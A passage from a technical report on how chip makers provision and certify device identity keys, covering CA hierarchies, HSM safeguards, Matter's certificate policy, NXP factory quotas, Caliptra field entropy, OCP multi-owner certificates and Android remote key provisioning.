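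Either company could also attack alone. The packaging contractor could try to extract the wafer secret from a chip, for example with the voltage glitches that CHIPS Alliance worries about. It would gain more if all the chips on a wafer share one secret, as the name "wafer authentication secret" may imply, because extracting it once could then expose thousands of small chips. The foundry could alter the circuit, and the altered chip would still have the right secret and get its certificate in the normal way.

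Separating the secret from the connection is more secure than wiring a key into every chip. A thief who steals the secrets for one wafer has to reach the appliance while it is still accepting chips from that wafer, and can't use them for the next one. But this protection depends on how the companies divide the work, and no signature on the finished chip records that division.

### When the vendor and the owner are different companies

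A cloud company may design its own chips, order them from a vendor, or buy standard products. Trippel and colleagues set out a different division of work for each case:

| Case | Who installs the UDS and collects the CSR | Who certifies the key | How the chip arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor and owner are the same | Owner | Owner, either at once or later from a secure database | Owner manages the whole process |
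| Vendor builds for one owner | Vendor, which sends the CSR to the owner | Owner, when it takes in the chip | With a UDS but no IDevID certificate |
| Vendor sells on the open market | Vendor | Vendor | With a certificate; only field entropy remains to be added |

The factory can collect certificate requests first and have them certified later, so it doesn't need a live connection to the authority and a network fault doesn't stop production. The owner can also leave out chips that failed later tests or never arrived, so fewer certificates are issued for unused chips.

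The delay gives someone time to add false CSRs to the database before the owner processes it. Encrypting the transfer protects the CSRs in transit, but it doesn't stop a dishonest vendor employee from adding false ones. The owner can check the HMAC on each CSR only if it has the HMAC key. Otherwise, it has to trust the vendor that the checks succeeded.

An owner that certifies chips on arrival can also connect each chip, obtain its self-generated certificate chain, and check that the chain leads back to the public key in the CSR. The owner can then send a nonce and check the response. A false CSR with no matching chip would fail this test. The test doesn't depend on the factory's HMAC key, but it can't show whether someone at the factory kept a copy of the chip's secret.

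In the second case, only the owner certifies the chip, which is enough for the owner's own network. An outsider checking the owner's claims about its chips gets no independent statement from the vendor unless the vendor also certifies the same key. This is mathematically possible, since any number of authorities can sign certificates for one public key.

OpenTitan also allows a design without a manufacturer's certificate authority. The chip signs its own certificate, and a verifier looks up the public key in a registry of genuine devices. The manufacturer can remove a single device from the registry, or replace its entry after an update changes the key. Anyone who can add keys to the registry can still register a key that belongs to no genuine chip, so OpenTitan requires the registry to accept entries only from authenticated parties.

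### Certifying keys at another site

Chowdhury and colleagues describe a flow that moves certification out of the factory. During the early tests, the contractor's machine reads each chip's public key and puts it into a manifest, a file that also identifies the chip. The contractor signs the manifest and sends it to a separate certificate facility. The facility writes a CSR for each key and has an authority sign the certificate. It then returns the certificates to the factory, which fuses or writes them into the chips during final testing and disables access to the storage.

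Certificates contain no secrets, so stealing one gives nobody the private key. Chowdhury and colleagues argue that a third party can therefore install them without extra risk, but this reasoning does not cover forgery. The facility writes the CSR without having the chip's private key, so the CSR cannot carry the usual proof that the requester holds that key. The facility has the manifest's signature instead, which shows that the file came from a holder of the manifest-signing key. If the contractor holds that signing key, it can add keys that never came from a chip. The description does not include a code that each chip computes for itself, as in Caliptra 2 and OpenTitan, although a manufacturer could add one to the manifest.

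### Time, yield and cost

CHIPS Alliance gives a figure of under 200 milliseconds for Caliptra to start up and generate its certificate chain, assuming a 400 MHz clock. This indicates roughly how long the chip's own calculations take. The time per chip on a production line must be longer, because the figure excludes electrical tests, fuse burning, data transfer and the HSM's work.

Small delays matter because testers are expensive and handle every chip. If a tester processed one chip at a time, 200 milliseconds per chip would add 23 days for ten million chips, and each additional second per chip would add 116 days. Factories reduce the delay by testing many chips in parallel, but the HSM then has to serve all of them fast enough.

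Speed is another reason to generate secrets outside the chip. OpenTitan says an HSM can produce high-quality secrets much faster than an OpenTitan chip, but gives no figure, and Chowdhury and colleagues call keys generated in advance cost-effective. The manufacturer saves time on the tester, but the secret then exists outside the chip. Network faults can also cause delays, so OpenTitan requires its appliance to store messages until the connection returns.

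CHIPS Alliance's guide gives no figures for cost or for *yield loss*, the share of chips that the process ruins. Some loss is likely because the factory cannot undo a burned fuse, so it can't correct a chip if a tester locks in the wrong seed or serial number. The factory can move such a chip to the Scrap state, in which Caliptra erases the secrets in its fuses. Moving a chip to Scrap requires no token, so the factory can always destroy a faulty chip, but anyone else who gains access to a good chip's lifecycle controller can destroy that chip too. If the authority has already certified the scrapped chip, the certificate remains valid until the vendor revokes it.

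## How the certificate authority is built and guarded

Manufacturers divide the CA into levels so that they very rarely use the most valuable key, and an attacker who gains control of a frequently used one can do only limited damage. If a single key signed every device certificate directly, anyone who gained control of it could forge any chip in the manufacturer's range, and verifiers could not distrust the key without rejecting every genuine chip.

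### Root, product and factory

Usually a root CA certifies one intermediate CA for each product, the product CA certifies one or more CAs for each factory, and the factory CAs certify the devices. Microsoft's *X.509 certificate attestation* gives an example of a finer division, in which a manufacturer has an intermediate CA for each factory and another for each production line.

The levels differ mainly in how often they sign. Suppose a company makes 20 products and has five factory CAs for each. The root signs 20 certificates and the product CAs sign 100 between them, but the factory CAs may sign ten million a year. The root can therefore stay *offline*, which means its HSM has no network connection and staff carry each request to it on a storage device. A factory CA must respond while chips are on the tester, so it needs a connection to the production line, which exposes it to the people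 and machines there.

A manufacturer can leave out the factory-level CA and sign all certificates at headquarters. This keeps CA keys out of contractors' buildings, but a network fault stops production unless the factory can collect requests and wait for the certificates.

DICE complicates a common safeguard, the limit that a CA's X.509 certificate can place on how many further CAs may appear below it. A factory CA that certifies ordinary devices can have a limit of zero, but a DICE chip often contains an embedded CA, so its factory CA has to allow at least one. A thief who extracts such a chip's key can also sign certificates with it. Verifiers should therefore take the chip's identity from the certificate that the factory CA signed, and ignore any different name further down the chain.

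### NVIDIA's levels

NVIDIA's *TPM Certificates* (2026) describes who holds the keys for one product, a switch tray that connects processors in a rack. The tray signs attestations with a TPM key that NVIDIA calls the initial attestation key. The last column below follows from the position of each key and is not from NVIDIA.

| Level | Key | Where it is | What a thief could forge |
|---|---|---|---|
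| L1 | Root CA | An internal NVIDIA service called ISS ORCA | CAs and devices for any product under this root |
| L2 | Product CA | A system at NVIDIA's headquarters | Factory CAs and devices for this product |
| L3 | Provisioning-facility CA | Several for each manufacturing facility | Any number of devices that seem to come from this CA |
| L4 | Initial attestation key | The TPM in one tray | Attestations from that tray |

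NVIDIA does not say whether the root is offline or how many people must approve its use. Having several CAs in each facility limits the harm if one fails. If four CAs had each certified a quarter of the trays, verifiers that stopped trusting one CA would reject only that quarter, and the factory could continue with the other three.

The TPM comes with a second key, the endorsement key, which the TPM's manufacturer has certified. This key can only decrypt, and according to NVIDIA it is used to prove ownership of the TPM. A factory CA could use it to check a request by encrypting a random value that a TPM could recover only if it held both the endorsement key and the attestation key in the request. A request made with a key pair generated on an ordinary laptop would fail this check. NVIDIA does not say that its factory CAs make it.

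The description covers only the TPM in the switch tray, so it doesn't show who holds the issuing keys for NVIDIA's GPUs. But according to NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View*, every attestation identity in its GB200 switch system has a certificate chain that ends at an NVIDIA CA, whether the key is in a TPM or in another root of trust.

NVIDIA signs its files of expected firmware measurements under a separate certificate hierarchy from the one for device identities, according to the page for its device identity service. If the two hierarchies share no keys, a thief with a device-issuing key could issue a certificate for a fake device but could not sign a false list of approved firmware.

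### What published fingerprints are good for

NVIDIA's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* lists one root, one product CA for the switch tray in the company's VR NVL systems, and four L3 CAs. It gives a SHA-256 fingerprint for each, which is a hash of the whole certificate. A verifier that receives a root certificate from an unfamiliar server can hash it and compare the result with the published fingerprint before deciding whether to trust it.

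A verifier that already trusts the root can check the lower certificates by their signatures, but the other fingerprints can help it detect theft. If someone stole the L2 key and created a new factory CA, that CA's certificate would have a valid signature, but its fingerprint would not be on the list. The list would not help if the thief stole an existing factory CA's key, because the forged device certificates would be signed by a CA already on the list.

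The four L3 CAs are numbered 01, 02, 10 and 17, and NVIDIA does not explain the gaps. It may have left the missing CAs off its list or never created them. If the list is incomplete, a verifier that rejects every unlisted CA could reject genuine trays. An intruder who took over the website could also change the list, so a large customer should keep a dated copy and investigate any additions.

### What a hardware security module protects

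An HSM prevents an intruder from copying the CA's key, but not from using it. The HSM signs whatever an authorised caller submits, and an intruder who controls the server connected to it can usually act as an authorised caller. In many installations, the server sends only a hash of the certificate, so the HSM cannot check the certificate's contents.

If the HSM can produce 100 signatures per second, an intruder who controls the server for 48 hours could obtain about 17 million certificates for keys of their own choice. After the company regains control, the CA key is still secret, but the false certificates remain valid until verifiers are updated to reject them.

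Customers often ask whether an HSM is certified under FIPS 140-3, which has four security levels. Level 1 requires little physical protection. Level 2 requires tampering to leave visible evidence, such as broken seals. Level 3 requires the device to resist intrusion and erase its keys if someone opens it, and Level 4 is stricter. A laboratory tests the HSM against these requirements but does not examine the factory where it will be installed or the software that will send it requests, so the intruder in the example could have obtained the same 17 million certificates from a Level 4 device.

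The issuing software therefore has to check requests before it passes them on. It can confirm that a chip authenticated its request, that the chip's identifier is on the list for that factory, that nobody has already certified that identifier or public key, and that the names match the product. These checks stop a dishonest tester, but not someone who controls the server that runs them, unless the HSM itself runs the checks or accepts requests only from software the manufacturer has signed, as in OpenTitan's provisioning appliance.

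### How fast the HSM has to sign

A factory that makes ten million chips a year, with two certificates per chip as in Caliptra 2, needs 20 million signatures a year, or about 0.6 per second on average. But if 1,000 chips reach the certification step within the same ten seconds, the HSM has to produce 200 signatures per second or the testers will have to wait.

An HSM's signing rate depends on the algorithm and on how many requests it processes at once, so a single advertised rate is not enough to show whether it is fast enough. A device that signs thousands of messages per second for many parallel callers may still take several milliseconds to sign each one.

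The newer ML-DSA signatures also take a variable amount of time to produce, because the signer computes a candidate signature, tests whether it could reveal something about the private key, and starts again if it could. A manufacturer that adopts both P-384 and ML-DSA-87 certificates should measure their signing times separately, with a realistic number of testers connected, and look at the slowest responses as well as the average.

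Spare capacity also lets an intruder obtain more certificates. In the weekend example, a limit of one signature per second would have reduced the number the intruder obtained from 17 million to about 170,000. The limit has to be somewhere the intruder can't change it.

### Key ceremonies and split control

A CA creates its most important keys in a *key ceremony*. Several people meet in a secure room, follow a written script, have the HSM generate the key pair, make encrypted backups, and sign a record of each step. A witness or auditor can later use the record to check that nobody made an extra copy. The ceremony matters because every later certificate depends on this key, and a secret copy made when the key is created might never be discovered.

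The same people usually receive parts of whatever unlocks the key, so that nobody can use it alone. *Secret sharing* does this mathematically. To require three people, the HSM picks random numbers *a* and *b* and computes

`f(x) = s + a·x + b·x²  (mod p)`

where *s* is the secret and *p* is a large prime. The first person receives f(1), the second f(2), and so on. Any three of these points determine the curve, and therefore *s*, which is its value at zero. With only two points, every possible value of *s* remains equally likely. If five people hold shares, the CA can lose two of them and still unlock its key, while a thief has to corrupt or rob three people.

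Split control works well for an offline root because the group can meet each time the key is used. A factory CA may have to sign ten million device certificates, far too many for the group to meet for each one, so the group unlocks the CA once and it then signs automatically for weeks or months. During that time, only the request checks and the limits on the HSM protect it from misuse.

### Quotas and signed logs

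NXP, a maker of microcontrollers, has published tools for provisioning its chips in factories that the customer does not trust. In the method that NXP's *User Guide* describes, the HSM is a smart card, and the card carries the customer's limits into the factory:

1. At its own site, the customer loads the card with its settings, the keys for signing device certificates and log entries, and a *production quota*, the maximum number of devices the factory may make.
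2. The customer seals the card. The configuration program then no longer works on it.
3. The factory connects the card and a new chip to a computer, and NXP's program runs the exchange between them.
4. The program adds a record for the chip to an audit log, which also contains the chip's certificates.
5. The customer checks the log with the matching log key and extracts the certificates.

The card can issue up to four customer certificates for each chip. It also receives NXP's own certificate for the chip family, presumably to recognise genuine NXP chips. A separate command checks a chip's response against NXP's root and intermediate certificates.

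The quota limits the harm from a factory that makes extra devices to sell, but customers have to set it above the order size to allow for failures. If a customer orders 100,000 devices and sets the quota at 105,000, a dishonest factory with no failures could make 5,000 more. The log contains a certificate for each device, so the customer can compare those certificates with the devices it received and refuse service to any others.

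A factory might try to hide the extra devices by deleting their records. A signature can show that a record is genuine but may not reveal that another is missing. NXP provides a command to read the card's provisioning counters, and a customer can compare their values with the number of records. Another command checks that a log belongs to a particular card, which prevents a factory from submitting another card's log.

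NXP's tools are for small controllers, and the suggested quota in its template is one million devices. The same approach could work for large chips if each factory CA had a quota equal to the number of chips expected in each production batch. The HSM would then stop signing at that number, even if an intruder controlled every computer connected to it.

### What the Matter policy requires

A *certificate policy* sets the rules that CAs in a system must follow. Most of the chip companies discussed so far have published little about theirs, but Matter, a standard for smart-home devices, has a detailed public one. The Connectivity Standards Alliance, the industry group behind Matter, adapted its *PKI Certificate Policy* (2024) from a policy by CableLabs. It covers the certificates that prove a device's vendor and product.

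Matter has many roots instead of one. Each root certifies intermediate CAs, which certify devices. A root may serve several vendors or only one, but an intermediate CA may issue certificates for only one vendor, and the vendor can restrict it further to a single product. The policy treats them differently:

| | Root for several vendors | Root for one vendor | Intermediate CA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum HSM certification | FIPS 140-3 Level 3 | FIPS 140-3 Level 3 | FIPS 140-3 Level 2 |
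| Audit | Independent firm | Internal | Internal |
| Publication of its certificate | Required | Required | Optional |

At each level, the CA may instead use an HSM certified to EAL4+ under Common Criteria, an international evaluation scheme. The policy also accepted the older FIPS 140-2, but only until 21 September 2026.

CAs must create their keys in a ceremony controlled by several people, and an independent third party must watch it or examine the signed record afterwards. Unlocking a CA key, backing it up, or any access to the HSM requires at least two people, or at least three if the CA uses secret sharing. The policy allows them to take part remotely over encrypted video. An online CA's key may remain active indefinitely once unlocked.

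CAs have to review their logs at least every three months and keep them for five years. Nobody who controls the signing key may remove logs from the system. An intruder who obtained false certificates the day after a review could still go unnoticed for almost three months, unless an alert prompted an earlier review.

The audit rules are weakest for intermediate CAs, which sign the device certificates. Their operators only have to attest that they carry out periodic internal audits, although these CAs issue by far the most certificates and may be close to the production line. The policy gives no reason for this. One possible reason is that each intermediate CA can certify only one vendor's devices, so a failure mostly harms that vendor and its customers. This reasoning would be less convincing for AI chips, where an outside verifier may suspect the vendor itself.

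Before serving a vendor, a Matter CA checks that the company exists, does business at its stated address and belongs to the Alliance, and that its representatives are authorized to act for it. For each key the vendor generates, the CA checks the signature on the CSR to confirm that the requester holds the private key. The policy does not require the CA to confirm that the key is inside a real device, so a vendor could obtain certificates for keys on an ordinary computer and still pass every required check.

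The CA may also generate device keys and deliver them to the vendor, but it must delete its copies within two weeks. Vendors may keep encrypted backups of their devices' private keys. Google's DICE profile forbids the equivalent.

The names of root and intermediate CAs must be understandable to people, but device names need not be. Each CA must keep names unique, although it may issue several certificates with the same name to the same vendor. The policy forbids the standard X.509 fields that would confine a CA to certain names. Instead, a vendor number in the intermediate CA's certificate limits that CA to one vendor. A verifier needs Matter's own rules to compare this number with the one in the device certificate, because general-purpose X.509 software would not make the comparison.

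Under Matter's policy, a certificate's validity period should suit the device's expected life and the strength of the cryptography, but there is no set number of years. The policy limits each certificate to 600 bytes, which keeps certificates small enough for cheap devices but rules out ML-DSA-87, whose signature alone is more than seven times that size. To use ML-DSA-87, Matter would have to raise the limit or change the certificate format.

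After a disaster, a CA must be able to resume issuing certificates within 24 hours. For a company that makes ten million chips a year, a one-day stop would hold up about 27,000 chips.

The policy is public, but the documents in which individual CAs explain how they comply with it are confidential. The Alliance may release an edited version of a root CA's document on request. IEEE's disclosure rules for suppliers call for more openness.

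### Certificates or a list of keys

Instead of signing a certificate for each chip, a vendor can list the chips' public keys in a registry, as OpenTitan allows and as Google does for Android devices. The two methods place the burden on different parties:

| | Certificates | Registry |
|---|---|---|
| What the factory has to guard | A CA key or access to one | The integrity of the key list and access to the upload |
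| Connection during production | Needed, unless the CA is on site or signs later | None; the factory can upload the list afterwards |
| What the chip stores | A certificate, or a signature to rebuild it | Nothing extra |
| What an offline verifier needs | The root certificate | A recent copy of the registry |
| How extra identities become visible | Only when someone presents one, unless the CA keeps a reliable log | As entries that the registry's operator can count |

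With a registry, the factory no longer needs to hold the CA key, but the vendor still needs each chip to authenticate its public key, because a dishonest contractor could add false keys to the upload. The registry also needs a signing key, or some other way to prove that its answers are authentic. The vendor can keep that key at headquarters, away from the production line.

A verifier can check chips offline if it has downloaded a copy of the vendor's registry. The copy can list hashes instead of public keys, because the chip can send its key and the verifier can look up the hash. At 32 bytes per hash, a list of ten million chips takes up 320 megabytes. ML-DSA keys are much larger, but their hashes are the same size. The copy will not include chips that the vendor has registered since the last download, so the verifier has to reject them or connect to the registry.

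If a verifier has to connect to a registry for every check, the registry's operator learns which chip is being checked and when. A vendor that runs the registry could also give different verifiers different answers, or shut the service down while the chips are still in use. Certificates avoid these problems as long as the verifier needs only the signature chain. Checking whether a certificate is still valid may again require a connection. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* describes a service for this, which reports the status of device certificates in real time.

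### Would public logs help?

Hidden issuance has also been a problem for website certificates. Several browsers now require most of them to appear in public logs, where website owners can look for certificates they never requested. A chip vendor could log its device certificates in the same way.

Such a log usually stores its entries in a *hash tree*. The log hashes each certificate, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. The operator can sign this final hash, and anyone can detect later alterations because changing any entry changes it. The proof that a certificate is in the log consists of the neighbouring hashes on the path from that certificate to the final hash. For ten million certificates, this takes at most 24 hashes, or 768 bytes. A server can store the proof with its chip's certificate, and a verifier can check it offline using only the signed final hash.

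The log is useful only if verifiers reject certificates that are not in it. Otherwise, a forger can leave false certificates out. Verifiers also have to compare their final hashes, because a dishonest operator could keep two versions of the log and show each to different verifiers.

A harder problem is detecting certificates for chips that were never made. A website's owner can recognise a certificate that should not exist, but a fictitious chip has no owner to complain. An auditor can look for repeated keys or identifiers and compare totals. If a vendor reported two million chips and the log had 2,050,000 entries, the vendor would have to account for the other 50,000, which might be scrap, spares or forgeries. The comparison needs a count from someone other than the vendor, such as the foundry or the packaging contractor. Even with that count, the vendor could hide a few thousand false identities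 among the chips it reported as scrap.

Vendors may object that a public log would reveal their production volumes to competitors and make chips easier to track. The log could store a hash of each certificate combined with a random number that only the chip's owner receives. This would hide the identities but not the number of entries. To hide the total as well, a vendor could open the log only to auditors, but everyone else would then have to trust the auditors' count.

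## How identities are renewed after the chip has shipped

The factory burns the UDS into fuses once, and the IDevID key pair is derived from it, so neither can change during the life of the chip. If a thief copied the UDS before delivery, the owner cannot replace it and may never find out. CHIPS Alliance considers renewable security, the ability to restore trust in a device after a compromise, a basic principle of Caliptra's design. It therefore wants owners to rely on the IDevID as little as possible in daily operation and provides a way to renew the keys above it.

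### New randomness from the owner

Caliptra has four 8-byte slots of fuses for field entropy, which the owner can fill with random bits after delivery. The chip computes its LDevID from the UDS and all four slots. In simplified form:

`LDevID key pair = KDF(UDS, slot 0 || slot 1 || slot 2 || slot 3)`

An owner renews the identity of a new chip in four steps:

1. The owner tells the chip to burn random bits into one or more slots.
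2. The owner resets the chip, which computes its new LDevID and signs a certificate for it with the IDevID key.
3. The owner checks this certificate and registers the LDevID in its inventory.
4. From then on, the owner accepts the chip's alias keys only if their certificates lead back to the registered LDevID.

The alias keys change as well, because they depend on the same secrets.

A thief who copied the UDS while the chip was in a warehouse can compute the IDevID key and the LDevID key for blank slots, but not the LDevID key for slots the owner filled later. The thief can still generate an unrelated key pair, call it an LDevID, and sign a certificate for it with the stolen IDevID key, and that certificate would pass a signature check. CHIPS Alliance therefore advises owners not to accept any other LDevID based on the IDevID's signature after registration, unless the chip repeats the whole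 procedure.

Owners may fill as few slots as they like, but each slot holds only 64 bits. If only one is filled, a thief with the UDS could try every value, derive the public key for each, and compare it with the chip's certificate. The search would take about seven months at a trillion keys per second, a rate that would require an enormous computing cluster. With two slots filled, it would take about 10^19 years at the same rate. Caliptra's threat model assumes that any algorithm with less than 128 bits of security provides none. By that standard, each renewal needs two slots, and a chip has enough for two renewals.

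This may explain why the specification describes four 8-byte slots in one passage and two 16-byte slots in another, both totaling 32 bytes. The more recent fuse map in CHIPS Alliance's provisioning guide has four 8-byte slots, each in its own section of the fuses.

Owners can also leave the slots blank. The LDevID is then no weaker than the IDevID, but anyone who steals the UDS can compute both.

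### The first connection has to be safe

The owner has to assume that a thief may already have the UDS when the chip arrives. The IDevID's signature on the new LDevID certificate is then weak evidence, because the thief could have made the same signature. A thief with network access could intercept the real chip's response during registration and replace it with a certificate for their own key. The owner would register the thief's key as the chip's identity and trust it from then on.

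CHIPS Alliance says the registration procedure must withstand a remote attacker who has the UDS, but leaves the method to the owner. For example, a technician could connect each new server by cable to an isolated machine in a locked room and read the LDevID there before the server joins any other network. This takes time for each server, but the owner only has to do it once per renewal.

The method also assumes that nobody can extract the field entropy afterwards. That is reasonable when the threat is theft in the supply chain, because the chip is now in the owner's building. It is less reassuring for an outsider who distrusts the owner, because the owner has physical access to the fuses and the outsider cannot verify which LDevID the owner registered. An outsider who relies on the IDevID instead is still exposed to the original theft of the UDS.

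Repairs create another gap. If a chip goes back to the manufacturer after its owner has filled the slots, someone who reads the fuses there gets both the UDS and the field entropy. The owner should register the chip again when it returns, preferably after filling unused slots.

There is no general online service for checking whether a Caliptra LDevID certificate is still valid. CHIPS Alliance suggests that owners keep a list of the LDevID certificates they accept or, failing that, revoke a certificate authority further up the chain.

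Nobody can empty a filled slot, so the first owner may leave no empty slots for the next. CHIPS Alliance designed field entropy mainly for buyers of new parts and does not expect second-hand buyers to be able to use it. A chip with full slots still works, and the new owner can issue its own certificate for the existing keys. But the new owner can't shut out someone who extracted the chip's secrets under the previous owner. A company that plans to resell its chips could leave two slots empty so that the buyer could renew the identity once at full strength.

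### Certificates from several owners

An owner can also keep the chip's key and replace the certificate. The Open Compute Project is drafting a specification for this, with contributors from AMD, Google, NVIDIA and Broadcom. In the draft, any organisation that runs its own certificate authority can certify a key on a chip, and several can do so at the same time.

A data-center operator has two reasons to issue its own certificates. First, its chips may come from many vendors, each with a different root, but its verifiers would need only the operator's root. Second, the operator would depend on each vendor's CA only when it checks a new chip. If someone stole a vendor's CA key a year later, they could forge new chips, but the certificates the operator had already issued would remain sound.

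A second certificate owner might be a tenant who rents the machine. The chip stores one certificate from the operator and one from the tenant, and whoever requests an attestation chooses which one the chip uses. Chips have little storage, so the draft requires them to supply only the certificate for the device's own key, and verifiers may therefore have to obtain the intermediate CA certificates separately.

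Each certificate owner also chooses which key to certify. For Caliptra the main choices are:

| Certified key | Changes that give the chip a different key | Who might choose it |
|---|---|---|
| IDevID | None | An owner who wants one certificate for the life of the chip |
| LDevID | New field entropy | An operator worried about theft of the UDS before delivery |
| First-firmware alias | New field entropy, different first firmware, a different security state or a different owner key | A tenant who wants to know that the operator has not changed these settings |

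After one of these changes, the chip no longer has the private key that matches the certificate. The Open Compute Project calls this *deactivation*. It differs from revocation, in which an authority declares that verifiers should no longer accept a certificate, even if the chip still has the matching key.

Deactivation is reversible, because a chip that returns to earlier firmware derives its earlier keys again. A tenant's certificate for the alias key of release 1 stops working under release 2 but works again after a downgrade. This is convenient after a failed update but dangerous if release 2 fixed a vulnerability, because an attacker who can downgrade the chip also makes the certificate work again. A certificate owner who wants to exclude release 1 permanently needs a revocation list or a similar mechanism.

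New field entropy is different because the chip cannot return to the earlier fuse values. But a thief who had already extracted the old LDevID private key could still use it on another machine, so the owner has to remove the old LDevID from its list as well as burn the new bits.

### A certificate request that identifies the chip

Before certifying a key, the owner's CA must verify that the key belongs to the chip. SPDM already has a command that requests a CSR from a device, but the device signs the CSR only with the key being certified, so the CSR does not show which device holds that key.

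The Open Compute Project therefore proposes an *envelope-signed* CSR:

1. The CA tells the chip which key it wants to certify and which existing certificate chain should vouch for that key. It also sends a 32-byte nonce.
2. The chip creates a CSR for the key.
3. The chip puts the CSR and the nonce into a message, together with codes for the inputs that the key depends on.
4. The chip signs the message with an attestation key from the existing chain, such as the vendor's.
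5. The CA checks the signature, the nonce and the codes before it issues the certificate.

The draft defines four codes, one each for the owner's entropy fuses, the first mutable code, later mutable code, and a key that the owner has installed. With these codes, the CA does not need to study the chip's design to know what kinds of change would deactivate the certificate.

The envelope also helps chips that cannot make an ordinary CSR for every key. Caliptra does not generate a CSR for its LDevID key, so owners who want to certify that key currently need a proprietary method. In the Open Compute Project's format, such a chip fills the CSR's signature field with zeros and signs only the envelope. The CA then has no direct proof that the chip holds the LDevID private key, so it has to trust the firmware that produced the envelope.

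A thief who has a new chip's UDS can also derive its attestation keys, sign an envelope around a false LDevID and include the CA's nonce. An envelope that chains back to the vendor therefore does not make the first connection safe, and the operator still needs the locked room or something equivalent.

Much of the draft was still missing as of 31 January 2026. The section on discovering which keys a chip has was empty, so two vendors could implement the same certificate request and still differ in how an owner finds the key to ask for. The section on confidential computing, which protects data from a machine's operator, was also empty. The sections on installing a certificate and requesting a particular one named the relevant SPDM command or parameter but gave no further details. Revocation is outside the draft's scope.

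### How Android renews keys over the network

Registering chips by hand works better for data centers than for phones. Android's Remote Key Provisioning (RKP) system renews attestation keys automatically.

Before RKP, manufacturers installed attestation private keys in phones at the factory. According to A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes*, many phones had to share each key so that nobody could use it to track an individual phone, which meant that revoking one leaked key could affect a whole production batch. Bires (2022), in *Upgrading Android Attestation*, writes that Google switched to RKP so that it could restore trust in devices after a compromise and so that factories would not have to handle secret keys.

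The new process works like this:

1. Each device generates a permanent key pair, and the private key stays in its secure hardware.
2. The factory reads out the public key, and the manufacturer uploads it to Google.
3. When the owner first connects the device to the internet, the device generates a set of attestation key pairs.
4. It gets a challenge from Google's server and returns a signed request that contains the challenge and the new public keys.
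5. The server checks the request against the uploaded public key and issues certificates for the attestation keys.
6. The device repeats steps 3 to 5 when the certificates expire or it runs out of unused keys.

Bires puts the validity of these certificates at up to two months in general.

The Android Open Source Project's *Remote Provisioning HAL* describes a permanent key pair that comes from the UDS. In the full design, this key pair starts a DICE certificate chain that ends at KeyMint, the secure component that manages keys for apps. KeyMint signs the requests instead of the permanent key, and the chain lets the server see which firmware the device started. Google wants to use this information to withhold certificates from devices whose software it knows to be compromised. Once the owner installs a corrected version, the device can obtain certificates again without a recall.

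The Android Open Source Project divides the introduction of RKP into three phases:

| Phase | Where the permanent key is | Who extracts or certifies its public key |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "Degenerate" DICE | In the trusted execution environment, an isolated area that runs sensitive code | Device manufacturer |
| 2. DICE | Where only the read-only startup code, or an extension of it, can use it | Device manufacturer |
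| 3. Chip vendor certification | As in phase 2 | Device manufacturer and chip vendor, each in its own facilities |

In phase 1 the device presents a single self-signed certificate, so the server gets no evidence about the earlier stages of startup. Phase 3 adds a second record from earlier in the supply chain. If a phone factory uploaded a public key that did not come from a real chip, the chip vendor would have no matching record.

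Manufacturers can also certify the permanent keys with their own CA and store the certificates on the devices. The Android Open Source Project discourages this. A manufacturer that chooses it has to pass an audit of its factory's physical security, its CA and HSM configuration, and its incident response plans. This is much stricter than Matter, which accepts internal audits for the CAs that certify its devices.

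Each app on a phone gets a different attestation key, so two apps cannot use the keys to recognise the same phone. Google also separates its servers so that the one that checks a device's permanent key does not see the attestation keys. Bires concludes that Google cannot link the permanent key to the attestation keys. That is true as long as Google keeps the servers separate, which phone owners cannot verify.

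### What short-lived certificates change

A stolen attestation key stops working within about two months, even if nobody notices the theft. Stealing the permanent key is more serious because the thief can request new certificates whenever the old ones expire. But Google can refuse requests from that one device without affecting others, which it could not do with the shared factory keys.

The main drawback is that devices depend on the issuing service. A phone that stays offline until its certificates expire cannot produce a valid attestation until it reconnects. This is a small problem for phones, but an operator who isolates its data center from the internet would need its own issuing service or some way to carry requests and certificates in and out. The service also has to run for as long as anyone uses the devices. If it stopped for two months, the whole fleet's certificates would expire.

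Ten million devices that each renew one certificate every two months need about two signatures per second on average. Android devices keep a supply of keys for different apps, so the real load per device is several times higher, but ordinary servers can still easily handle it.

The transition has taken longer than Google first planned. RKP was optional in Android 12, and Bires announced that it would be mandatory in Android 13. But according to Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation*, RKP support was still optional in Android 15, and only devices that launch with Android 16 have to use RKP exclusively. A-SIT Plus instead gives Android 15 as the version that made it compulsory. Android 14 moved RKP into a module that can be updated separately from the rest of the system, according to Android Open Source Project's *Remote Key Provisioning*.

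Bayton's *What is the key attestation root certificate change in 2026?*, a guide for organisations that manage Android devices, says that most modern Android devices use RKP, but gives no number. Older phones with factory keys cannot switch to renewable ones, so verifiers will have to handle both kinds for years.

### Keys that follow the firmware's security version

AMD uses a different method in server processors that attest encrypted virtual machines. The processor derives its signing key, called the versioned chip endorsement key, from its firmware's security version numbers and secrets unique to the chip. The key changes when AMD raises a security version number but not with minor releases, whereas a DICE alias key changes with every release.

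The derivation works in one direction. Newer firmware can compute the keys for older versions, but older firmware cannot compute the keys for newer ones. A simple way to achieve this is to start with the secret for the highest possible version and hash it once for each step down:

`secret(n − 1) = H(secret(n))`

Firmware with security version 3 receives secret(3). An attacker who breaks into it can calculate secret(2) but not secret(4). Once the owner updates to version 4, a verifier that requires the new key will reject the attacker.

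AMD, rather than the processor, certifies the new key. Verifiers can download the certificate for a given chip and version from an AMD server without contacting the chip, so AMD must know the public keys in advance or be able to compute them. If it computes them from a copy of the chip's secret, anyone with access to that copy could also impersonate the chip.

### Replacing a certificate authority

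A CA can renew its certificate or its key. The two are easy to confuse but have very different effects on devices already in use. The root certificates that Google has published for Android attestation include examples of both:

| Root key | Certificate valid from | Certificate valid until |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | May 2016 | May 2026 |
| Same RSA key | November 2019 | November 2034 |
| Same RSA key | November 2021 | November 2036 |
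| Same RSA key | March 2022 | March 2042 |
| New P-384 key | July 2025 | July 2035 |

The first four certificates contain the same public key, so any of them can verify everything that key has signed. A phone from 2017 may still present the oldest certificate, which has expired, but a verifier can use the newest of the four instead. Extending the expiry date this way requires no change to the phone, but it doesn't help if someone has stolen the root key or if the key's algorithm has become too weak.

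Moving to a new root key requires new certificates signed under it. Google asked developers to add the P-384 root to their verifiers by January 2026. RKP devices began receiving certificates under it in February and were due to use it exclusively by 10 April. They obtained the new chains through ordinary renewal, so nobody had to recall or reprogram them. Phones with factory keys cannot renew their certificates this way, so they stay under the old root.

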